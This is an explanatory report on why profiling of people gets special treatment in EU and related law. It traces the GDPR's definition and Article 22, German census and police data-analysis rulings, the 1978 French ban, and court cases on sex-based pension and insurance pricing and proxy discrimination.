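# Why profiling of people is treated differently from other automated judgments

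## What counts as profiling, and what it is compared with

Profiling is the use of computers to evaluate people. Software uses data about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan, do a job well, fall ill or buy a product. Banks, insurers, tax offices, employers and advertisers do it. The European Union's main law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations handle information about people. The GDPR and several newer laws set special rules for profiling that do not apply to most other automated uses of people's data.

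An automated judgment is any conclusion that a machine reaches without a person working it out, and it need not involve profiling. For example, a camera measures a car's speed, a computer reads the number plate, and a fine goes out in the post without anyone looking at the case. The fine would rest on profiling if the authority followed the driver's habits over time and set the amount accordingly, counting earlier speeding and other recent violations. This example comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). The Working Party was the joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018.

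### The definition and its three elements

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any form of automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The article's examples are analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences and interests, reliability, behaviour, or location and movements. The words "in particular" introduce these examples, so the list is not exhaustive.

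According to the Working Party, processing meets the definition of profiling only if it is automated, uses personal data, and aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

The automation requirement is easy to meet. Article 4(4) covers "any form" of automated processing, so an activity can count as profiling even if a person takes part. A bank employee who uses a computed credit score to decide on a mortgage is using the result of profiling.

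Personal data, under Article 4(1), means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A number plate, a customer number or a trail of phone locations counts, even without a name, if someone can tie it to an individual. Personal data also includes conclusions that an organisation draws about a person. A credit score is personal data about the borrower, as are the payment records behind it, and the Working Party held that people can challenge errors in both.

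Article 9 treats some personal data as special category data. This covers data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation needs an additional legal ground to use any of these. Profiling can create special category data from ordinary data. For example, the Working Party notes that a record of someone's food shopping, combined with data on the quality and energy content of the foods, may reveal their state of health.

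Profiling differs from most other automated judgments because it aims to evaluate a person. A parcel-sorting machine processes personal data when it reads names and addresses, but it assesses nothing about the recipients. A speed camera is a closer case because it records behaviour and location, both of which Article 4(4) mentions. But the system only compares a measured speed with a limit and does not assess the driver. The Working Party was cautious, writing that a fine based on speed camera evidence "does not necessarily involve profiling".

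Profiling does not require prediction either. The Working Party treated a fine as a decision based on profiling if the amount depends on an assessment of the driver's record, such as whether the driver has offended before. That check concerns only past conduct.

In the October 2017 draft of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that classifying people by age, sex or height could be profiling whether or not anyone meant to predict anything. Under the final text of February 2018, whether sorting people by known characteristics is profiling depends on the purpose. A shop that counts its customers by age band to get an overall picture of them draws no conclusion about any one customer. If it uses the same age bands to guess what a particular customer would like to buy, it is evaluating that customer.

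The shop example concerns totals, so it does not settle whether using a known trait to make a decision about an individual is profiling, as when a gate at a fairground ride turns away a child who is too short. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) examined Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Article 15 also used the phrase "certain personal aspects", which Bygrave took to mean matters of character, such as a person's abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs. A purely physical measurement such as blood type or reaction speed would be unlikely to qualify alone, though it could if someone used it to judge how careful a person is. On that reading the height gate is not profiling. The argument does not carry over perfectly to the GDPR, whose list of examples includes health and location as well as the kinds of examples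 in the 1995 article, which were work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

Bygrave draws the line more finely with examples from banking. A cash machine does not evaluate a customer when it refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty, but the bank's computer does evaluate the customer's creditworthiness if it refuses on the basis of an analysis of their payment history. An automated decision on a pension claim that considers only the claimant's income and assets falls between the two. Bygrave saw no obvious answer there but found solid grounds for counting it as an evaluation, since the two figures together give a reasonable indication of creditworthiness.

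### Making a profile and applying it

Bygrave divided profiling into two stages. Profile generation is searching data for patterns to form a set of assumptions about people. Profile application is treating a particular person in light of those assumptions.

In an example with invented figures, a lender has records on 10,000 past borrowers. Its software finds that 1,000 of them had paid at least two bills late in the year before they borrowed, and that 120 of those (12%) later defaulted. Of the other 9,000, 270 (3%) defaulted. This pattern is the profile, and finding it is called generation. A woman called Ana then applies for a loan. Her record contains two late phone bills, so the software gives her a 12% risk of default, and the lender turns her down because its limit is 10%. Using the profile to assess and reject her is called application. Real credit scoring combines many more features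 but follows the same steps.

The 12% was calculated entirely from other people, and the lender applied it to Ana because her record resembles theirs. The figure would still be correct even if she would have repaid every instalment. The Working Party made the same point about a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, because it only describes a likelihood. The patient can add a statement to the record, for instance with the result of a more thorough examination. Ana could do the same, and if one of the phone bills had arrived on time, she could have the entry corrected.

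The past borrowers have a stake in this too, because the lender used their data to build the profile. Article 15 of the 1995 directive restricted only the use of profiles, as Bygrave pointed out, although limits on use were likely to affect their creation indirectly. The GDPR covers both, and the Working Party stressed that this includes collecting data to create profiles.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued its own recommendation on profiling in 2010. The recommendation divides profiling into collecting data, analysing it for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. It excludes processing that involves no inference, meaning no conclusion beyond what the person stated. The GDPR's definition has no such exclusion, so the driver's list of earlier offences can count as profiling. The Council of Europe has since updated its definition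 to name machine learning systems, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

### Solely automated decisions

Profiling is easily confused with automated decision-making, but the GDPR treats them as separate ideas. Article 22 concerns decisions that an organisation makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This report calls these "solely automated decisions". The article traces back to a French statute of 1978.

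A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when a computer cancels a contract, denies housing benefit or refuses entry to a country. It has similarly significant effects when, for example, software refuses an online credit application or rejects a job candidate with no human involvement. In the Working Party's view, most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, though repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble might meet it.

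A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies whatever the software produces without influencing the result. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. If a loan officer had properly reviewed Ana's application before refusing it, the refusal would have been based on profiling but not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice tightened this rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

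An ordinary speeding fine is an automated decision made without profiling, and on the Working Party's reading, Article 22 can apply without profiling. A data broker that sorts consumers into marketing segments and sells the lists is profiling them, whether or not an automated decision follows.

Profiling without such a decision is lawful if the organisation has a legal basis for it and respects the GDPR's general principles. For example, an online retailer may use a customer's address to deliver a parcel because the contract requires it, but the Working Party did not accept the same justification for a profile of the customer's tastes, even if the small print mentions one. The rules for solely automated decisions are stricter. The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they complain, although the text uses the word "right". Such decisions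 are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards apply, such as the chance to reach a human and contest the result.

### Where the law singles profiling out

Besides the GDPR, three EU laws contain rules on profiling. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is the GDPR's counterpart for police and prosecutors. The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. All three refer to the GDPR's definition of profiling or repeat its wording, and privacy statutes in several US states follow that definition closely. In the table, "trigger" means that the rule applies because profiling takes place, and "example" means that profiling is one of several activities the rule covers.

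| Rule | What it does | Role of profiling |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 21 | Lets people object to processing that rests on a public task or on legitimate interests; an objection to direct marketing always succeeds | Example |
| GDPR Article 22 | Prohibits solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Example |
| GDPR Article 35(3)(a) | Requires an impact assessment before systematic and extensive automated evaluation that feeds decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Example |
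| Law Enforcement Directive Article 11 | Prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law allows them with safeguards; bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of special category data | Example in the general rule, trigger in the ban on discrimination |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(d) | Bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Trigger |
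| AI Act Article 6(3) | Lets minor tools in listed sensitive areas escape high-risk status, unless they profile people | Trigger |
| Digital Services Act Article 26 | Bans platform advertising that targets people through profiling with special category data | Trigger |
| Digital Services Act Article 28 | Bans platform advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor | Trigger |
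| Digital Services Act Article 38 | Requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a recommendation option without profiling | Trigger |
| State privacy laws in Virginia, Colorado and other US states | Let residents opt out of profiling that feeds decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Trigger |

The GDPR mostly mentions profiling as an example. In later EU laws, it determines which rules apply, so whether an activity fits the GDPR's 2016 definition matters more now than when the GDPR was new. The AI Act is the clearest case. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in one of the listed areas is "always" high-risk if it profiles people, however minor its task. US law is less uniform. Utah's privacy act, as passed in 2022, contains no right to opt out of profiling. California's regulations, adopted in 2025, instead give people a right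 to opt out of automated technology that makes significant decisions about them, with compliance due from January 2027.

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, but the duties that come with high-risk status have not yet started. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

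In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that the package would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could make the same decision. The current test of necessity is strict. The Working Party's example of a case that might pass is an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, too many for staff to sift by hand. A draft that circulated among the member states early in 2026 seemed to drop the change to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its removal.

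The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by late October.

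## A person should not be reduced to a data record

The oldest argument for special rules on profiling rests on human dignity. On this view, an organisation that acts on a profile alone treats the person as a thing to sort. The objection also applies to accurate profiles, so Ana, the rejected loan applicant, could raise it even if her 12% risk figure were exactly right.

The argument entered European law through German judges, who developed it in disputes over compulsory surveys, and French legislators, who wrote it into a ban on certain automated decisions. The EU later adopted a weaker form of the ban.

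### The German census cases

Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable, and no statute can authorise a violation. Article 2(1) protects the free development of personality, which the state may restrict for good reasons. Germany's highest court reads the two articles together in every case below, so the state can justify a measure that restricts the wider right only if the measure does not violate dignity itself.

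The Federal Constitutional Court's *Microcensus Case* (1969) began when a woman in Bavaria refused to let survey officials in. A federal law required a random sample of the population to answer questions about their households and work and, after a 1960 amendment, their holidays. The two forms contained 60 questions. Some covered who in the household had gone away for five days or more, when and where they went, how they travelled and what kind of place they stayed in. The district authority in Fürstenfeldbruck fined the woman 100 marks for refusing. The local court thought the holiday questions invaded her privacy and referred them to the Constitutional Court.

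The judges wrote that the state would violate dignity if it claimed the right to "register and catalogue a human being in his or her entire personality", even anonymously. On their account, then, making such a record is wrong whether or not anyone later uses it against the person. They nevertheless upheld the law. They held that the state was barred only from a sphere of life that is secret by its nature. Holidays were not part of that sphere, because officials could have found out the same things without a survey, though with much more effort. Confidentiality rules also kept the answers anonymous.

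This test protects people poorly once computers can combine records, because facts that are each visible to outsiders can together reveal a great deal. The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) addressed this problem when thirty people challenged a new census law. The law required people to state their religious affiliation, occupation, employer, journey to work and rent, among other things, or risk a fine. Section 9 let officials use some of the answers to check and correct the civil registers. Statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to ministries, other public bodies and municipalities.

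The court rejected the idea that some data is harmless. A computer can store a fact indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other collections into a partial or nearly complete personality profile. The person then has little control over whether the profile is accurate or how others use it. The purpose of the data and what others can link it to therefore matter more than how intimate it is. The court also said that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

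The court derived from this a right to informational self-determination, which means that people may, in principle, decide how their own data is disclosed and used. The state may restrict this right through a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. The census questions met that standard because their purpose was to produce statistics and the answers alone could not yield personality profiles. The judges said they would have seen it differently if officials could link the answers to other authorities' sensitive records, or if the state introduced a uniform personal identifier.

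The court struck down the comparison of census answers with the registers and the transfers to ministries and municipalities, because people could not tell who would use their answers and for what. It upheld transfers to scientists without names or addresses. It also required extra safeguards, including written notice of people's rights, early deletion of identifying details and a rule against sending census officials to work close to their own homes.

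German law thus rules out compiling a complete catalogue of a person. Any less complete profile needs a justification, which becomes harder to supply as the profile grows more complete. Neither case involved a decision by a machine. The judges objected to assembling the profile, which happens before any decision is made.

### A French ban on decisions by profile

A similar fear arose in France through a scandal. In the early 1970s the government was secretly building SAFARI, an automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals. It would have given each person a single identifier across all public registers and files, according to the *Rapport Tricot* (1975), the report of the commission that later examined such projects. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that *Le Monde* made the project notorious in March 1974 with a headline that played on the name and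 suggested a hunt for the French. The government renamed the system and appointed the commission, which worked in the open and reported in September 1975. A bill followed in August 1976.

SAFARI was a plan to link files and did not involve automated decisions, but the bill also contained a rule about them. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces that rule from the French bill to the GDPR and finds its reasons in a 1977 report that J. Thyraud wrote for a Senate committee. The committee had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States, which resemble the scores now used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though it admitted that human decisions can be wrong. It also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has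 to interpret the law. The committee was thinking of the distant future, not of a particular French system.

The government's draft of the bill forbade courts and public administration from making decisions that appraised human conduct solely on the basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the rule to private organisations and made it stricter for courts, which could not base such a decision on that kind of processing even in combination with other grounds.

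The final Article 2 was narrower than the government's draft in one respect, because it applied only to processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the version that senators adopted on 17 November, already contained that wording. The law of 1978 therefore separated judgment by profile from other automated judgments. It would not have covered a computer that worked out a fixed penalty from a measured speed.

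### From ban to qualified right

Very few countries copied the French rule over the next decade. The European Commission put a version of it into its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive and gave a reason the French senators had not stressed. It argued that when powerful institutions decide about people solely on the basis of their "data shadow", those people lose the ability to influence the decisions. Its amended proposal of 1992 added that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission wrote that this might become a major problem in future.

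The table follows the wording that Djeffal reprints, with the current GDPR text at the end.

| Text | Decisions it restricts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that appraise conduct solely by automated processing | None |
| French law, 1978 | Court decisions that appraise conduct by automated profile, even in part; administrative and private decisions that do so solely by profile | None |
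| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct solely by automated profile | None |
| Amended proposal, 1992 | Adverse decisions that rest solely on an automated personality profile | Contracts; authorisation by law |
| Directive, Article 15, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects | Contracts; authorisation by law |
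| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, with or without profiling | Necessity for a contract; authorisation by law; explicit consent |

In 1992 the European Parliament asked for exceptions to the rule, including one for consent. In return, it wanted people to have the right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavorable result. The Commission accepted the idea of exceptions but rejected the one for consent. Some governments reportedly questioned whether the directive needed such a rule.

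Article 15 of the final directive was much weaker than the French original. Bygrave explained that a member state could comply by giving people a right to object and letting the decision stand if nobody did. Even if an objection succeeded, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them unchanged. Under the exception for contracts, an organisation that granted an applicant's request did not have to offer any safeguards.

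The GDPR could have reversed this. The Commission's 2012 draft explicitly targeted profiling, although it now allowed profiling with consent. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a stricter text, under which profiling with legal or significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. A person would have had to assess each case and explain the result. That rule would have applied to Ana's bank even if a loan officer had looked briefly at her score before refusing her. The compromise that followed dropped "predominantly", kept consent, and made profiling one example of automated processing instead of the subject of the rule.

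Lawyers still disagree about that last change. Some hold that Article 22 applies only to decisions that involve profiling, as its predecessors did. Bygrave defended that reading with a co-author in 2017 but has since changed his mind. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, he treats profiling as one of two ways for a decision to come under the article, though he expects most of the systems it covers to involve profiling. He still sees the rule as rooted in fear for human dignity and reinforced by worries about error and discrimination.

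Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, calls for suitable mathematical or statistical procedures in profiling, to reduce the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. It also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, which Article 22 does not.

The dignity argument therefore lost influence as the EU rule gained exceptions, which the Commission proposed to widen again in 2025, and stopped singling out profiles. Djeffal found that Argentina, Morocco and Senegal still had the older, French-style bans, and that Morocco and Senegal also barred courts from using automated systems as support.

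### German police searches in 2006 and 2023

While EU law turned towards automated decisions, the German court continued to examine profiles themselves, including those that human officers use. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police forces across Germany searched for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until someone calls on them. According to *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Rasterfahndung*, an article by the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, the police agreed on a sleeper profile and asked registries, public offices and universities for data. They received 5.2 million records and analysed them for 18 months, but caught no sleepers.

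A Moroccan student in North Rhine-Westphalia challenged the search there, which a Düsseldorf court had ordered three weeks after the attacks. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled in his favour. It held that the police may screen people this way only if there is a specific danger to something of great importance, such as the country's security or a person's life, limb or liberty. The general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not specific enough. The headnotes base the ruling on the lack of a specific danger, so a more successful search would have failed the same test. Kett-Straub, in *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional*, a commentary on the case, called the ruling shocking news for the police and intelligence agencies.

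The state of Hesse went further in 2017, when it bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform drew automatically on three police databases, and also on telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of those cases the police wanted to avert a danger, and in the other 12,000 they were taking precautions against future crimes.

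Hesse's government justified its law by pointing to a series of murders across Germany by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed how poorly information moved between police systems. The judges accepted that the aim was legitimate and that automated analysis could be justified in principle. They objected to the breadth of the law and of a nearly identical one in Hamburg, which the Hamburg police had never used. Neither law limited the kinds of data or the methods of analysis for precautionary searches. According to the press release on the ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups "with just one click". Innocent people whose data had entered the system for another reason could also come under suspicion by mistake.

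The court declared the Hamburg provision on precautionary searches void. Hesse could keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but its police needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious offence, had to expect similar offences that would endanger lives or the state, and had to justify each search in writing. They could not use data from phone tapping, home surveillance or undercover work. The power to avert dangers stayed in force because the complaints against it were inadmissible.

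### Three concerns behind the dignity argument

The legal texts appeal to dignity for three reasons: to let people take part in decisions about themselves, to stop the state from cataloguing them, and to keep someone responsible for the outcome. Each reason calls for a different safeguard, and some support special treatment of profiling better than others.

In 1990 the Commission was concerned that people should be able to take part in decisions about them. Ana's bank could meet that concern by asking her about the late bills before refusing her, or by hearing her afterwards if it is really willing to change its answer. But a pension claimant whose income a computer has misread deserves a hearing just as much, although nobody has profiled them. Profiling makes the problem worse because people seldom know what a profile contains. The claimant knows their own income and can correct the figure,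 whereas Ana may not know that a phone bill counts against her.

A hearing would not have satisfied the German judges, because their objection to cataloguing applies even if the profile never leads to a decision, or if human beings make all the decisions, as officers did with hessenDATA. Of the three concerns, this one separates profiling most clearly from other automated judgments, since a speed camera or a parcel sorter forms no picture of anyone's personality. Its force depends on how much of the personality a profile covers. A lender that looks at two late bills does not come close to cataloguing a whole personality, and the court let the 1969 survey and most of the 1983 census go ahead. The objection therefore strongly supports strict rules for comprehensive profiles, but gives very little support for applying them to a simple credit score.

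The French Senate in 1977 and the Commission in 1992 worried about human responsibility. The safeguard is an official with the authority, time and knowledge to disagree with the computer. People can defer too readily to any machine, and an officer may trust a faulty speed reading as easily as a faulty profile. But a second instrument can check a speed. When a lender estimates that a borrower has a 12% chance of default, nothing has yet happened that would show whether the estimate fits that borrower. An official who wants to disagree therefore has less evidence, and accepting the number is easier.

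### Human officials also sort people

A common reply is that people sorted each other into categories long before computers. A clerk with a points table treats applicants much as software does. Bygrave notes that American credit scoring before the 1970s and favouritism in allocating French nursery places were both opaque without any machine learning. He also cites the legal scholar Malcolm Langford, who argues that rules should aim to minimise danger whether it comes from a human or a machine.

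The reply succeeds against any version of the dignity argument that objects to computers as such. If Ana suffers a wrong when software refuses her without a hearing, she suffers the same wrong when a clerk refuses her by following a table. A clerk can make an exception for an unusual case, but only if the clerk has some discretion.

In its 2023 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court gave a better answer, based on scale. It saw nothing unusual in police officers connecting old information with new. But the principle of purpose limitation, which ties data to the purpose of its collection, dates from a time when people made these connections by hand and their working hours limited how much they could discover. Analysis software is designed to remove that limit. The court therefore held that purpose limitation may be enough protection if a law restricts the software so that the police learn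 no more than they could have learned by slow manual work. If the police can learn more than that, the law needs a further justification.

By this reasoning, a program that gathers a person's movements, contacts and habits from many databases raises a new issue of dignity, but one that applies the clerk's points table does not. The GDPR's definition of profiling is broader and would include both programs.

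### A right that few people used

A more practical objection is that the right has made little difference. If people felt insulted when a machine judged them, one would expect many to have invoked Article 15 or Article 22. Yet the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on Article 22 until December 2023, in the SCHUFA case. In 2000, five years after the directive, Bygrave thought fully automated decisions were still far from widespread. The public alarm in France in 1974 and Germany in 1983 was about government files. Legislators added the rule on automated decisions in anticipation of a problem, without comparable protest.

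The rule is seldom used largely because of how legislators wrote it. An organisation can avoid it by giving an employee real influence over the outcome. Where the law leaves individuals to invoke the right, nothing happens unless they find out about the automated decision and object. Djeffal points out that organisations may be tempted to break such a rule in the hope that nobody will complain. The Working Party reads Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects.

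The small number of cases does count against Bygrave's suggestion in 2000 that the insult of being judged by a machine might itself be a significant effect under Article 15, even without a material loss. He added the condition that a considerable number of other people would have to find the reaction reasonable. The scarcity of complaints over twenty-five years provides little evidence that they would, but it does not show the opposite either, because many people never learned that a computer had decided their case. The people who refused the German surveys, by contrast, knew what the state wanted from them because it had sent them the questions.

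## A person should not be judged by the average of a group

The lender refused Ana because of how earlier borrowers had behaved. The equality argument for treating profiling separately starts from this use of other people's conduct. In its strongest form, the argument is that people have a right to be judged on their own record, even when the statistics about their group are sound. A speed camera doesn't raise this problem, because it measures one car and uses no information about other drivers.

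Judges developed this argument mainly in disputes over pensions, insurance, electricity meters and police checks. Many of these disputes involved little or no computing, but the pension and insurance cases closely resemble Ana's because the provider estimated one person's future from other people's records.

### A true statistic about women

For many years the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension scheme, which paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Mortality tables and the department's own experience showed that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees, so the average woman's pension would cost more. The department therefore deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from that of comparable men. In 1973 a group of women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights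 Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an employer that deducted more from women's pay than from men's for pensions because women as a class live longer. Both sides accepted that generalization. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed out that many women nevertheless die sooner than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and would get nothing for it in retirement. Because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, "even a true generalization about the class" could not justify the larger deduction. Similarly, he wrote, an employer may not refuse a tall woman a job that requires height because women are, on average, too short.

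The comparison is imperfect, since an employer can measure an applicant's height but cannot know when an employee will die. The department argued that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies, as when single workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. According to American figures for 1949 to 1951, a 20-year-old man could expect to live to 70.9 if married and 60.6 if divorced, yet few people thought it unfair to charge both the same.

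The court also noted that a white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. If accurate tables justified higher deductions for women, they would also justify setting deductions by race, which a law against race discrimination plainly could not allow. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion because it shows that accuracy alone cannot make a group average acceptable.

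The department also argued that it charged women more because of longevity, a factor other than sex. But it set the rates by sex, which only roughly predicts how long an employee will live. The judges added that heavier smoking among men might explain much of the gap in longevity.

A single rate still relies on an average. Suppose all 12,000 employees earned the same and each man had paid $100 a month. Each woman would then have paid $114.84, and a single rate raising the same total would be about $102.50. Men would pay 2.5% more and women about 11% less, and everyone's rate would reflect the average lifespan of the whole workforce. The ruling stopped the department from using the average of one sex but did not prohibit other averages. Employers could still consider the make-up of their workforce when they estimated a plan's total cost.

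A case from Arizona tested the rule five years later. The state's plan let its employees set aside part of their wages and, at retirement, draw a monthly payment for life from an insurance company that the state had selected. All the companies paid women less per month than men for the same contributions. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, had $199.50 a month withheld from her salary. Education Week (1983) reported that she would receive $320 a month for life, compared with $354 for a man who invested the same amount.

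Arizona argued that a woman's smaller monthly pension was worth about as much as a man's, because she would probably collect it for longer. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning as circular. The pensions are equal in value only if sex is used to predict how long each person will live, and Title VII forbids employers to do that. The insurers' tables distinguished people of the same age only by sex, ignoring smoking, alcohol, weight and medical history.

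The state also said that every available insurer used such tables. The judges replied that Arizona had chosen the companies and signed contracts with them, so it was responsible for their terms. An employer who cannot find an insurer that treats staff equally must provide the benefit itself or not offer it. *Norris* matters for profiling because many organisations buy scores from outside firms.

In both cases the court limited the financial consequences. The Los Angeles women did not get refunds, and *Norris* applied only to contributions made after the decision.

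### Sex and insurance prices in Europe

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different prices in new contracts from December 2007. Article 5(2) let governments permit proportionate differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

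Before the judges decided, Juliane Kokott advised them as Advocate General, a member of the court who gives independent opinions on cases. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010), she did not claim a general right to individual assessment. She thought insurers could legitimately, in principle, assess people in groups, because they have to forecast events that they cannot predict for any one customer. But EU law limits which groups they may use. An insurer could not set health premiums by skin colour, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it. She thought sex deserved the same protection because it is inseparable from the person, who has no influence over it. She also noted that sex, unlike age, does not change naturally over a lifetime.

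Kokott then questioned what the statistics showed. Lifespan depends heavily on work, family life, diet, drinking and exercise, and she thought these habits could no longer be clearly linked to one sex. Insurers used sex because it is much easier to record than these habits, but she thought convenience could not justify treating it as "a kind of substitute criterion" for the real causes. This argument would weaken if research showed that sex itself caused much of the difference in lifespan. Her comparison with race would still stand, because it does not depend on how good the statistics are. The directive already took a similar approach to pregnancy, since insurers may not charge women more for its costs even though only women incur them.

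In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result on narrower grounds. The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations if their risks differed. The court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the legislation. The directive was meant to bring in equal premiums, so it treated men and women as comparable. An exemption without an end date worked against that purpose, so the court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

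The judges did not adopt Kokott's broader principle that insurers may never use sex as a statistical stand-in. Their reasoning depends on the EU's earlier choice to require equal premiums. Kokott accepted that the Council could have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

### How a proxy can preserve the old difference

A study for the German insurance association forecast that the ruling would raise young women's car premiums by 11%, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. Kokott had expected increases for one sex to come with reductions for the other. But Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a January 2013 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report on the new tariffs headlined "More expensive for all".

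In Britain, the head of a price comparison site told Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* that customers who use the title "Mr" still often get higher quotes. He attributed this to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. A blog post, Back of Mind's *Sheilas wheels within Sheilas wheels*, says that the gap between men's and women's car premiums had grown much wider a few years later. A reader objected in a comment that this is a gap in average premiums. Such a gap can widen even if insurers quote the same price to a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. None of this evidence separates the effect of the ruling from other changes in the market.

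Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, distinguish two reasons why men's and women's premiums can still differ under unisex rules. Men and women may differ in something that itself affects risk, such as how far they drive, or another feature may act as a proxy for sex in the calculation.

An example with invented figures shows how the second effect arises. An insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers. Each man costs it €600 a year and each woman €400, regardless of engine size. Eighty men and twenty women drive powerful cars, while twenty men and eighty women drive small ones. The insurer deletes sex from its records and instead charges each customer the average cost for their engine size, which is €560 for powerful cars and €440 for small ones. The average man now pays €536 and the average woman €464,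 so €72 of the original €200 gap remains even though the insurer no longer uses sex to set prices. A woman with a powerful car pays €160 more than before.

Profiling software makes this problem worse, because it can combine hundreds of features that each reveal a little about a person's sex or ethnicity. Deleting the protected characteristic therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. It can also make the remaining inequality harder to find, since the organisation no longer has the data to check for it.

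### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law deals with proxies through two definitions, set out in the 2000 directive on race and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. The directive permits direct discrimination only in a few cases, such as when the characteristic is a genuine requirement of a job.

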